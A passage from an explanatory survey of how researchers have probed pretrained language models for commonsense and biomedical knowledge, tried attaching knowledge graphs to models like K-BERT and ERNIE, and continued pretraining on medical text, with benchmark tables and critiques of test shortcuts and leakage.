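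BERT may have filled gaps in its knowledge by guessing from names. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it ranked Rome just ahead of the correct answer, Florence, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. An Italian-sounding name alone could produce that list. BERT's accuracy also rose with how often the answer appeared in the training text, but not with how often the subject did, which is odd if it was learning facts about the subject. Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT might only have learned which names occur together.

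The scoring in the ConceptNet row, which tests everyday knowledge, can be too strict. For "Birds have ___", the expected word was "feathers", but BERT-large ranked "wings" first. For what a joke would make you want to do, it ranked "cry" and "die" ahead of "laugh". A blank that can reasonably be filled in so many ways is a poor test of common sense, and researchers already had a test in which each question has one right answer.

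### Winograd schemas

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Such a pair of sentences is called a Winograd schema, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis on language understanding. In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the schemas as a test of machine intelligence.

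The reasoning behind the test comes from Bar-Hillel. *How Commonsense Knowledge Helps with Natural Language Tasks* (Xie and Pu, 2021) credits him as probably the first to call for common sense in language programs. The trophy sentences depend on the same fact as his pen and inkstand sentences, that a container must be bigger than its contents. Levesque changed one word instead of the word order, and asked what a pronoun refers to instead of which sense a word has.

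He also added rules to exclude pairs that are too easy. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a history whose authors include two of the test's builders, gives examples of pairs that break these rules. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy because pills can't be pregnant. A sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast is too easy because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Bar-Hillel's story of the toy box would break the rule against such word associations because it contains the word "toy".

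The examiner uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A rule such as "pick the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right exactly half the time. A model can score above 50% only by using the changed word.

Good schemas are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard set has only 273 sentences. At the only contest based on the challenge, in 2016, six programs tried 60 pronoun problems taken mostly from published writing, and the best answered 58% correctly. Most of the others relied on knowledge that their builders had entered by hand. That knowledge covered only the published examples, so these programs did no better than guessing on new ones.

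### The first scores for BERT and its relatives

A language model can take the test without learning any new task. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and let the model score the two resulting sentences:

score = (1/n) Σₖ log p(wₖ | context)

Here n is the number of words. For BERT the context is every other word in the sentence, and for GPT-2 it is only the words before wₖ. The model's answer is the sentence with the higher score. The nine models tested got between 51% and 69%. BERT-large got 62%, RoBERTa-large got 69%, and people got 92%.

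Zhou and colleagues then edited items from several common-sense tests so that the right answer should change in a predictable way. A model that prefers "People usually like wealth" to "People hardly like wealth" should reverse its choice when "hate" replaces "like". They counted a pair of items as consistent if the model got both right or both wrong, so guessing would give 50%. When the edit added, deleted or replaced a word, BERT-large was consistent on 26% or 27% of the pairs, and RoBERTa-large on 29% to 44%.

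Scores this far below chance show that the models weren't guessing. They mostly kept their original answer after the edit, which made them right on one version and wrong on the other. They evidently relied on the words that hadn't changed, the same habit that causes errors on Winograd's pairs.

Scores then rose sharply. In November 2019, researchers introducing a new collection called WinoGrande reported 90.1% on the 273 sentences, using a model fine-tuned on problems of the same type. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a thesis on such tests, describes WinoGrande as thousands of fill-in-the-blank items that paid online workers wrote in imitation of Winograd schemas. Kocijan and his co-authors consider many of these items flawed.

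### Shortcuts in the test items

Some of the original sentences broke the rules because they could be solved by word association. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often repair roofs and hardly ever repair trees, so the word "repaired" is enough to suggest that "it" is the roof. In 2018 Trichelair and colleagues found 37 such sentences among the 273, or 13.6%.

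That can't explain a score of 90%, because even if the model got all 37 right that way, it still answered about 209 of the other 236 correctly, which is 89%. Leakage is a more serious possibility. The schemas had been on the web for years, so the training data of a model trained on web pages may have included them or discussions of them. According to Kocijan and colleagues, Elazar's group argued in 2021 that leakage, remaining shortcuts and lenient scoring together accounted for much of the apparent progress. When the group corrected for these, the scores of existing models fell significantly.

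The test's creators concluded that a program can solve Winograd schemas without having general common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in a 2011 email to Davis. He thought a prize would attract clever engineers to one narrow kind of sentence and leave the larger problem unsolved.

### Common sense tests in 2026

In February 2026 a new question of this type spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there too, a fact the question leaves unstated. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, report that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that only five of 53 models in a follow-up test were reliably right.

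But answering "drive" doesn't prove common sense either, since a model might say it for any journey. Li and colleagues therefore went back to pairs. They wrote 100 scenarios in which a small edit removes a hidden obstacle and reverses the sensible choice. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the problem that a couch is too heavy to carry. They measured how often each model chose the option that the obstacle calls for, with and without the obstacle. The difference between the two rates is 1 for perfect judgement and 0 for a model that ignores the obstacle.

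| | Obstacle present | Obstacle removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Nine of the ten models scored lower than the human raters, mainly because they identified obstacles that weren't there. The human score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the raters had largely agreed.

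A further experiment by Li and colleagues suggests how the mistake comes about. They tested seven smaller open models, varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving is right at every distance, but six of the models favoured walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their preferences followed nearly the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, shifted slightly towards driving. The seventh model chose driving at every distance because its preference for walking was weaker overall, but its curve had the same shape.

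Newer models have already overtaken these. Scores on SimpleBench, a set of just over 200 trick questions about space, time and social situations, give an idea of how quickly models have improved. *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* introduced the benchmark with a human average of 83.7% and a best model score of 41.7%. By late 2025 the leading model scored 76.4%. Tabbit (2026), a site that records benchmark results, lists a score of 86.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The human average comes from only nine people, so a three-point lead means little, but the best models no longer score far below it.

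It is less clear how far a good score carries over to other tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 open models on four well-known common-sense tests, including WinoGrande, and on eight tasks that depend on things left unsaid. After adjustment for model size and general ability, the test scores consistently helped predict two main skills: tracking a character's false beliefs and judging whether a story is physically possible. They did not predict well whether a model would recognise sarcasm. Cleaned-up versions of the tests predicted no better than the originals. The models were fairly old and some tasks had fewer than a hundred items, but the results give little support to the idea that common sense is a single ability that one test can measure.

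### Forty-nine thousand biomedical facts

Most training text relies on common sense, but specialist facts may appear in only a few documents outside a general model's training data. In *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2021) adapted LAMA to test models for such facts. Their probe, BioLAMA, has about 49,000 triples covering 36 relations, such as which drugs treat a disease, what symptoms it has and which proteins a chemical affects. The triples come from the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD), the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) and the biomedical part of Wikidata.

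BioLAMA is harder than LAMA for reasons unrelated to medicine. Its answers average 4.5 word pieces, compared with one in LAMA, and the model has to produce all of them without a list to choose from. Sung and colleagues also removed every triple whose answer is part of the question, such as "iron deficiency" and "iron". In LAMA, nearly 13% of the items contain the answer in the question.

They tested BERT and two models trained on PubMed, a large archive of biomedical papers. BioBERT is BERT with further training on PubMed, and Bio-LM also has a vocabulary drawn from it. They gave each model manual prompts, written by experts, and learned prompts. The learned prompts replace the template's words with vectors, which a program adjusts on a separate set of triples until the model answers as well as possible.

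With manual prompts, BERT's first answer was right 0.86% of the time on average. BioBERT managed 1.75% and Bio-LM 5.72%. Learned prompts raised Bio-LM to 7.28%, the best result, and the right answer was among its first five 18.51% of the time. The percentages of correct first answers look worse beside two simple rivals:

| Source | Always the commonest answer | Search program | Bio-LM, manual prompts | Bio-LM, learned prompts |
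|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTD | 11.13 | 5.06 | 1.77 | 2.99 |
| UMLS | 9.67 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 8.25 |
| Wikidata | 5.76 | 7.03 | 11.97 | 10.60 |

On two of the three sources, the best model did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer for each relation. It did clearly better than the program only on Wikidata. Part of the benefit of learned prompts may also come from guessing, because the examples used to adjust them reveal which answers are common. The table fits this explanation, since learned prompts helped most on UMLS, where always giving the most common answer works well, and slightly hurt on Wikidata, where that strategy works worst.

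### "Pain" for almost any disease

When Sung and colleagues asked Bio-LM for the symptoms of pituicytoma, a rare brain tumour, its first three answers were "headache", "headaches" and "pain". For parosteal osteosarcoma, a bone tumour, they were "pain", "bone pain" and "pain and swelling". Its first answer for intravascular fasciitis was also "pain". These are sensible guesses for any illness, and nearly 28% of the model's first answers about symptoms were right, several times its average.

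To measure the habit, they hid the disease as well as the answer, which made the prompt "___ has symptoms such as ___". The prompt bias is the correlation between the probability the model gave each answer for this prompt and how often that answer had come first when the disease was visible. It would be near 0 if the answers depended on the disease, and near 1 if the disease made no difference. All the language models scored above 0.6, well above the search program.

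The bias was partial. When the question was about treatment, Bio-LM listed antivirals for influenza and antibiotics for Haverhill fever, a bacterial infection, so it was clearly using the disease's name. BERT had the strongest bias, which made it look reliable when Sung and colleagues replaced a disease's name with a synonym, such as "joint inflammation" for "arthritis". Its accuracy hardly changed, because a model that ignores the name gives the same answer whichever name is used.

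The same problem appears with everyday facts. Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?*, asked BERT what 100 different things are made of, and "wood" ranked high for most of them, followed by "metal" and "glass". BERT's answers can also fail to reflect the relation in the question, not just the subject. When the researchers asked BERT-large for a word's synonym and then for its opposite, the first answer was the same in 58% of cases, as one would expect from vectors that place "enjoyable" close to "dull".

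### When the wording hides what a model knows

Probes can also underestimate a model's knowledge, because a clumsy template may keep the model from producing a fact it holds. Petroni and colleagues therefore argued that LAMA gives a lower bound on that knowledge. They compared the model to a database that stores a relation as "works-for" and returns nothing when queried for "is-working-for". But their argument assumes that every right answer reflects knowledge. If some are lucky guesses like "pain", the score can be too high, and both errors may occur in the same test.

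*Rewire-then-Probe* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed that a probe can miss much of what a model knows. Its test, MedLAMA, has 19 biomedical relations with 1,000 questions each. With existing probes, a model's top ten answers included the right one at most 3% of the time. The researchers suspected that the models had trouble filling in long names, so they briefly adjusted the models and had them choose from a list of names instead.

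The adjustment uses 10,000 ordinary sentences from PubMed, each cut in two. The model learns to match each beginning with its own ending by minimizing

loss = −log [ exp(cos(q, a) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(q, xⱼ) / τ) ]

where q is the vector of the beginning, a is that of its real ending, the xⱼ are the vectors of the pieces it has to choose among, and τ is a setting that controls how sharply the model must separate them. This takes less than a minute and uses none of the test's triples. To answer a question, the program then picks the names whose vectors are closest to the question's.

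The share of questions with a right answer in the first ten rose to 24% for PubMedBERT, a model trained only on biomedical papers. Part of the gain could come from having a list to choose from, but BioBERT rose from 3% to 15%, and the older method behind its 3% also ranked names from the list. The 10,000 sentences didn't supply the facts either, since general-purpose BERT had the same adjustment and reached only 7%. Most of the difference must come from what the models had learned in pre-training. An expert who checked some of the answers found correct ones that were missing from UMLS, so these scores are a little low.

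More natural wording can help just as much. In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) tested the same Wikidata facts with templates and with Wikipedia sentences that state them. BERT-large got 30% right with templates and 72% with the sentences. Some of that increase doesn't reflect knowledge, because BERT had trained on Wikipedia and a full sentence contains more clues. In one of their biomedical examples, the model has to name the gene that encodes the "amyloid precursor protein", and the answer, APP, is the protein's initials.

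A probe score is therefore a weak measure of how many facts a model holds, but it can still help to compare models. Such comparisons have limits, since Shaier and colleagues found that many models changed rank between templates and natural sentences. In the biomedical ranking, however, models trained only on biomedical text came first with both kinds of question, ahead of general models with or without some added biomedical training.

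All these biomedical scores come from small models, most of them from 2019 to 2021. The largest that Shaier and colleagues tested had 355 million weights, while GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. In *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge*, Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds of model on everyday facts from ConceptNet. GPT-3 clearly did better than its smaller predecessors but still missed many answers. BERT's score of 0.86% therefore doesn't show how much today's large models can recall about medicine.

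## Attaching knowledge graphs to pre-trained models (2019–2023)

The biomedical probes suggested that small pre-trained models had learned few specialist facts from their training text. Medical databases already listed many such facts, so an obvious remedy was to connect the model to a knowledge graph, a store of triples such as (amoxicillin, is a, penicillin). In *K-BERT*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) argued that this would also take less computation than more training. A model needs many sentences that mention both paracetamol and colds to learn that one treats the other, but a graph can record the fact in one triple.

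Most methods follow the same procedure:

1. Find the names of people, places, drugs and other things in the sentence. Researchers call these things entities.
2. Link each name to its entry in the graph.
3. Fetch the triples for that entry, or a vector that summarises them.
4. Feed these to the model along with the sentence.

Linking names poses the same problem as word sense disambiguation, because "Apple" can mean a company or a record label. Many methods leave the linking to a separate program such as TAGME, which links names to Wikipedia articles.

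### Three ways to add a fact about Tim Cook

In Liu and colleagues' example, the sentence is "Tim Cook is visiting Beijing now" and the graph contains the triples (Tim Cook, CEO, Apple), (Beijing, capital, China) and (Beijing, is a, city).

K-BERT inserts the triples as text, directly after the names they describe. The result is "Tim Cook CEO Apple is visiting Beijing capital China is a city now", which is unreadable and seems to put Apple in Beijing. K-BERT therefore gives BERT a different set of position numbers:

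| Word | Tim | Cook | CEO | Apple | is | visiting | Beijing | capital | China | is a | city | now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Position given to BERT | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

"Is" now follows directly after "Cook", as in the original sentence. But it also has the same position as "CEO", so K-BERT has to stop the inserted words from mixing with the rest. It does this by adding a number Mᵢⱼ to each attention score:

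weight(i, j) = exp((qᵢ · kⱼ + Mᵢⱼ) / √d) / Σₘ exp((qᵢ · kₘ + Mᵢₘ) / √d)

Mᵢⱼ is 0 if the two words belong to the same branch, such as "Cook" and "Apple". Otherwise, as with "Apple" and "China", it is −∞, which makes the weight 0. "Apple" can still affect the result indirectly, by changing the vector for "Cook", which the rest of the sentence uses in the next layer.

ERNIE, which Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, built from BERT, adds no words. It links "Tim Cook" and "Beijing" to their entries in Wikidata and fetches a vector of 100 numbers for each. An earlier program, TransE, has trained these vectors so that adding the vector for a relation to the vector for its subject gives roughly the vector for its object. Tim Cook plus "CEO of" therefore lands near Apple. The first six layers of ERNIE process only the words. Each of the other six merges the vector w of a name's first word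 with the entity's vector e:

h = g(W₁w + W₂e + b₁)

new w = g(W₃h + b₂)

new e = g(W₄h + b₃)

The W's and b's are learned, and g is a fixed nonlinear function. So the vector for "Tim" can reflect his connection with Apple even though the company's name never appears. To teach the network to use the entity vectors, Zhang and colleagues hid some of the links in Wikipedia text and trained it to predict which entity belonged to which name. They also gave it a wrong entity 5% of the time so that it would learn to cope with linking errors.

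*K-ADAPTER* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) left all 355 million weights of RoBERTa unchanged and attached a smaller network, an adapter, with about 42 million weights. The adapter takes in RoBERTa's vectors at three depths, and its output goes to the classifier alongside RoBERTa's. It was trained to name the known relation between two entities in each of 5.5 million Wikipedia sentences. If one of those sentences mentioned that Tim Cook runs Apple, the adapter may have stored that fact in its weights. It can then use the fact when processing a sentence about Cook in Beijing, without looking anything up.

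Freezing RoBERTa's weights preserves the facts already stored in them. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) later found that BERT lost 53% of its stored facts when all its weights were fine-tuned for question answering, and 35% when they were fine-tuned to rank search results.

The designs also differ in how easy they are to correct. If Apple appoints a new chief executive, K-BERT needs one edited triple, ERNIE needs new entity vectors, and K-Adapter needs more training. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhen, Shang and colleagues, 2022) identifies the need for new vectors as a drawback of all methods like ERNIE.

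Peters, Neumann and colleagues introduced a fourth model, KnowBert, in *Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations* (2019). It resembles ERNIE but links names to entries itself. For each name, it considers up to 30 possible entries and averages their vectors, giving more weight to entries that fit the sentence better, so it doesn't have to choose just one. Every word in the sentence can then draw on the averaged vectors through attention.

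### The reported gains

The papers on all four models report improvements. Most of the scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, but the Words in Context score is accuracy.

| Model | Task | Without the graph | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT | Find medical terms in patient records | 92.5 | 94.2 |
| K-BERT | Pick the best answer to a legal question | 86.4 | 87.5 |
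| K-BERT | Pick the best answer to a financial question | 83.9 | 84.9 |
| ERNIE | Say what type of thing a name refers to (Open Entity) | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| ERNIE | Name the relation between two entities (FewRel) | 84.9 | 88.3 |
| KnowBert | Same word sense in two sentences? (Words in Context) | 65.4 | 70.9 |
| K-Adapter | Say what type of thing a name refers to (Open Entity) | 76.2 | 77.5 |
| K-Adapter | Answer trivia questions from retrieved text | 48.8 | 52.9 |

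The gains were mostly small, and they disappeared on tasks that don't require outside facts. K-BERT did no better than BERT at judging whether Chinese reviews were positive, because the emotional words in a review are enough to tell. ERNIE did about as well as BERT on GLUE.

More text sometimes helped nearly as much as a graph. Liu and colleagues trained a second BERT with a large collection of Chinese questions and answers added to its training text. It scored 87.2 on the legal questions without a graph, and adding the graph raised the score only to 87.6. But on medical terms, the extra text added 0.2 points and the medical graph added 1.7.

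KnowBert did best on recalling facts. When filling gaps such as "Adidas was founded by ___", it had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.31, compared with 0.09 for BERT. (This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a model that always ranked the right answer first would score 1.) But the vector that KnowBert fetches for Adidas came from Wikipedia's text, not from triples. In early experiments, Peters and colleagues tried vectors built from Wikidata's relations, but these did not improve the results. Like the Wikipedia method of the 2000s, KnowBert did not need its outside knowledge to be neatly structured.

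Results for commonsense knowledge followed a similar pattern. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Align, Mask and Select*, used ConceptNet to turn Wikipedia sentences into 16 million multiple-choice questions and trained BERT-large on them. Its accuracy on the CommonsenseQA test rose from 56.7% to 62.2%. However, the test is closely related to the graph. For example, the right answer to a question about where you could find a shark before it was caught is Tomales Bay, and ConceptNet contains the triple (shark, AtLocation, tomales bay). Cui and Chen (2021), in *Enhancing Natural Language Representation with Large-Scale Out-of-Domain Commonsense*, gave their models facts about the causes and effects of events from a different collection, and gained 0.4 points with BERT and 2.4 with RoBERTa.

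### Random facts and noise

Adding a graph to a model changes the network, the input and often the amount of training, as well as the available facts. To isolate the effect of the facts, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, changed only what each method injected. In one version, the sentence about Tim Cook might come with a triple about a river or a football club, drawn at random from the same graph. In another, the model received random numbers instead of facts. They made each replacement during both fine-tuning and testing, and ran every version five times.

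| Model and task | No graph | Matching facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, medical terms, medical graph | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| K-BERT, medical terms, general encyclopedic graph | 92.5 | 93.48 | 93.55 | 93.80 |
| K-BERT, names in financial news, word-meaning graph | 86.1 | 87.49 | 87.35 | 87.15 |
| ERNIE, Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| LUKE, reading test (SQuAD) | – | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |
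| KnowBert, Words in Context | – | 69.53 | 69.25 | – |

LUKE is a version of RoBERTa with added vectors for Wikipedia entities. On medical terms, K-BERT gained 1.50 points over BERT with the right facts and 1.29 with noise. The 0.11-point difference between matching and random facts is smaller than the variation between runs. KeBioLM, a biomedical model that uses UMLS, was slightly better at finding disease names with random facts (88.57) than with matching ones (87.96).

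Fu and colleagues also gave a trained copy of ERNIE the matching entities and then random ones, and compared the vectors passed to its classifier. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was generally above 0.98. On TACRED, a relation extraction test, more than 99.6% of the model's answers stayed the same.

The exception was FewRel, where ERNIE scored 87.87 with matching entities and 85.62 with random ones. Fu and colleagues distrusted this result because the task is to name a Wikidata relation, and the difference between two entities' TransE vectors is roughly the vector of the relation between them. The injected vectors may therefore contain the answer. Zhang and colleagues had removed the relevant facts from the graph before training ERNIE, and they still saw a similar drop, from 88.32 to 85.79, when they took the entity vectors away. But TransE can often reconstruct a missing triple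 from the others, so removing the facts may not have removed the answers. Either way, ERNIE can use its entity vectors when they bear directly on the task.

### Why useless facts might raise a score

If random facts and noise help as much as real facts, the benefit must come from something other than the facts' content. Fu and colleagues suggest that the injected items work like data augmentation, which varies the training examples slightly so that a network can't simply memorise them. Matching facts, random facts and noise all reduced the gap between ERNIE's errors on the training examples and its errors on held-out ones. A large gap is a sign of memorising. They present the data augmentation explanation as a hypothesis and allow for others.

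Alternatively, part of the benefit may not be real. Fu and colleagues copied the "no graph" scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning those models, so differences in how the two teams trained their models could explain some of the gap between BERT and K-BERT with noise. ERNIE, KnowBert and LUKE had also learned from entities in an earlier round of training, which the control left in place. Whatever they learned then would raise their scores with any kind of injection. This second objection doesn't apply to K-BERT, because it adds facts only from fine-tuning onwards.

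The models' designs help explain why wrong facts did so little harm. K-BERT restricts which words an inserted fact can influence, and without that restriction it did worse than plain BERT on the legal questions. ERNIE's training deliberately included wrong entities. These protections may also limit how much both models gain from correct facts.

The facts in the graph may still be useful for some purposes. Apart from FewRel, the tasks in the control rarely require a particular fact. A model can usually recognise a drug name in a patient record from the words around it, and BERT was already scoring 92.5. Fu and colleagues did not repeat the control on fact recall, where KnowBert had gained most. They also worked almost entirely with BERT and RoBERTa, and only with injection during fine-tuning, though they note that injection during pre-training had had some success.

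### A smaller graph of concepts

Fu and colleagues blamed the size and untidiness of the graphs. Wikidata has more than 80 million entities, and the more triples they added for each name, the less it mattered whether the facts were matching or random. They therefore tried a simpler kind of fact, which places an entity under a general concept. The concepts came from WordNet, which has only 117,000 of them. For example, they added "(Grumpy Cat cat animal)" to the end of a sentence about the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat.

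| Task | BERT | Matching concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.47 | 75.09 |
| FewRel | 84.89 | 87.34 | 83.43 |
| TACRED | 66.00 | 66.54 | 61.04 |

Scores were now higher with the right facts than with the wrong ones, which Fu and colleagues took as support for their diagnosis, but the evidence is thin. On TACRED, scores with random concepts varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 8.84) that the difference means little. The gap is clearest on FewRel, the one task where ERNIE had already done better with matching facts, and much of it arises because random concepts lowered the score to below BERT's. With the right concepts, the score was no higher than ERNIE's with ordinary Wikidata entities.

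They also gave ChatGPT 50 examples from TACRED. It answered 44 correctly with no added triples, 44 with ordinary triples and 46 with concepts. Two extra correct answers out of 50 could easily be due to chance, and this test had no version with random facts.

### How much the models absorbed

Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, had already tried to measure how much of a knowledge graph gets into a model. An ordinary probe was too unreliable for this. When they trained a simple classifier 100 times to detect which triples K-Adapter had learned, the results were stable for only about 10% of the triples.

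Hou and colleagues instead compared each entity's vector before and after the injection. A small network learns to produce the entity's new vector from a weighted mix of its old vector and the old vectors of its neighbours in the graph. If Apple's vector has a large weight in the mix for Tim Cook, the model has probably absorbed the link between the two. They counted a triple as absorbed if the neighbour's weight was above 0.1.

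By this measure, ERNIE and K-Adapter each absorbed less than 30% of the triples. The figure was 10.09% for the triples in K-Adapter's training sentences, and it varied widely by relation:

| Relation | Triples K-Adapter absorbed |
|---|---|
| Part of | 17.25% |
| Place of birth | 10.95% |
| Country | 0.12% |
| Date of birth | under 0.01% |
| Date of death | under 0.01% |

Hou and colleagues suspect that dates score so badly because language models handle numbers and time poorly. The low totals depend partly on the cut-off of 0.1, which they chose by rule of thumb. An entity's weights add up to 1, so at most nine of its neighbours can exceed the cut-off, and a country with thousands of neighbours is bound to score badly.

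In an experiment that depends less on the exact percentages, Hou and colleagues trained K-Adapter again, using only the tenth or so of its sentences that matched absorbed triples. It scored 75.95 on Open Entity, compared with 75.94 for the version trained on all the sentences, so the other nine-tenths evidently contributed almost nothing to this task. The number of sentences about a fact also had almost no correlation (−0.0055) with how well K-Adapter absorbed it.

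Still, K-Adapter is the best evidence that some facts do get in. Wang and colleagues ran a control of their own, with the extra layers attached but not trained on any facts. It scored 76.17 on Open Entity, about the same as plain RoBERTa, while the trained adapter reached 77.53. Extra weights alone therefore don't explain the gain. They also tested fact recall with LAMA's fill-in-the-gap questions:

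| Questions | RoBERTa | K-Adapter | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births and deaths | 4.8 | 7.0 | 12.1 |
| Wikidata | 27.1 | 29.1 | 33.9 |
| Wikidata, without answers that the name gives away | 20.1 | 23.0 | 26.2 |

The last row matters most, because K-Adapter can't have gained those three points just by guessing from names. But the adapter had trained on the same collection of facts that LAMA's Wikidata questions come from. A gain of two or three points after training on millions of sentences is modest, and BERT-large did better without any adapter.

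It is also unclear how much these facts contribute to K-Adapter's other results. Wang and colleagues trained a second adapter only on grammar, by having it predict which word in a sentence depends on which. This adapter scored 71.96 on TACRED, against 71.89 for the factual one and 71.25 for RoBERTa. On the trivia questions, its gain was almost nine-tenths of the factual adapter's. The factual adapter did clearly better only on Open Entity, where its gain was about twice as large.

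### Experiments since 2025

Several later experiments address the same question without repeating Fu and colleagues' control. In *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025), a report from a summer school, adding triples consistently made language models worse at completing short stories. The largest models were nearly perfect without the triples, which covered only word senses and types of names. Results were better on questions about the facts themselves. *Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy* (2025) connected graphs to three large language models and found consistent gains on questions such as where a person was born, but mixed results on a more complex set.

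*Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) trains models on questions that each come with one relevant fact and others drawn at random, so a model that treats all the injected facts as noise should do badly.

Even when an injected fact makes the right answer more likely, the model may not have learned that fact. *Writability and the Pathway* (2026) checked this with 50 control items, whose assigned answers also became more likely after the injection. With one form of prompt, the model gave 66% to 84% of them an answer that belonged to a different item with the same relation, much as the biomedical models had answered "pain" for almost any disease. With question-and-answer prompts, it did so for 4% to 36%.

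## Further training on medical, legal and financial text (2019–2026)

In the K-BERT experiments, extra training text helped with legal questions nearly as much as a knowledge graph did. Text is also much easier to use, since nobody has to build a graph or link names to it. The simplest method is to continue a general model's word-prediction training on a large amount of text from one field, which Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) called domain-adaptive pretraining in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. This method needs no labelled examples and leaves the network's design unchanged.

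Further training on a field's own text should help for several reasons. Specialist words such as "naloxone", a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, are rare in general text, so a general model has little chance to learn how they are used. Some everyday words also change meaning, such as "tears", which in a medical note can mean muscle injuries. Facts that general text seldom mentions, such as which antibiotics are penicillins, come up repeatedly in the field's own writing. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-trained Language Models in Biomedical Domain*, add the practical reason that biomedicine has few labelled examples but an enormous amount of plain text.

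### BioBERT and PubMedBERT

BERT learned from about 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) made BioBERT by training BERT further on 4.5 billion words of PubMed abstracts, which took eight graphics processors nearly 23 days. They then fine-tuned both models on the same labelled examples. In a sentence about "oral penicillin anaphylaxis" (a severe allergic reaction), BERT marked "penicillin anaphylaxis" as the name of a drug, while BioBERT correctly marked only "penicillin".

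BioBERT kept BERT's list of word pieces, which breaks "immunoglobulin" into seven fragments. In *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) argued that starting from a general model was a mistake in a field with so much text of its own. They built a new list of word pieces from 14 million PubMed abstracts and trained PubMedBERT from scratch on those abstracts alone. The new list has a single entry for "naloxone", which BERT splits into "na", "lo", "xon" and "e".

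Their comparison also included RoBERTa and ClinicalBERT, which is BioBERT with further training on hospital notes. All the tasks use PubMed abstracts, and the scores are F1:

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | BioBERT | ClinicalBERT | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find names of drugs and chemicals | 89.3 | 89.4 | 92.9 | 90.8 | 93.3 |
| Find names of diseases (BC5) | 81.4 | 80.7 | 84.7 | 83.0 | 85.6 |
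| Find names of diseases (NCBI) | 85.7 | 86.6 | 89.1 | 86.3 | 87.8 |
| Find names of genes | 80.9 | 80.9 | 83.8 | 81.7 | 84.5 |
| Say how a chemical affects a protein | 71.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 | 72.0 | 77.2 |
| Find interactions between drugs | 80.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 | 78.2 | 82.4 |

RoBERTa had trained on ten times as much general text as BERT and was hardly any better at these tasks, so the kind of text mattered more than the amount. More surprisingly, training on hospital notes made ClinicalBERT lose much of what BioBERT had gained from PubMed, and on drug interactions it did worse than plain BERT. Journal abstracts and hospital notes are both about medicine, but they are evidently different fields for training a language model.

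PubMedBERT beat BioBERT on five of the six tasks, usually by about a point. Unlike BioBERT, it was trained on no general text, and it also uses different word pieces, so these scores don't show how much each difference contributed.

The abstract of the BioBERT paper reports a gain of 12.24 points in question answering over earlier systems. Plain BERT had already beaten those systems by 7.0 points, so the biomedical text accounts for about five points of the gain. On the smallest data set, which has 355 relations between genes and diseases, the longest-trained version of BioBERT scored lower than BERT (79.7 against 84.6).

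These tasks also test reading more than recall, because the model only has to label the content of a sentence. BioBERT and PubMedBERT did better than BERT on the biomedical probes, which test recall of facts with no text to read, but they still missed most of the answers.

### Training on the wrong field

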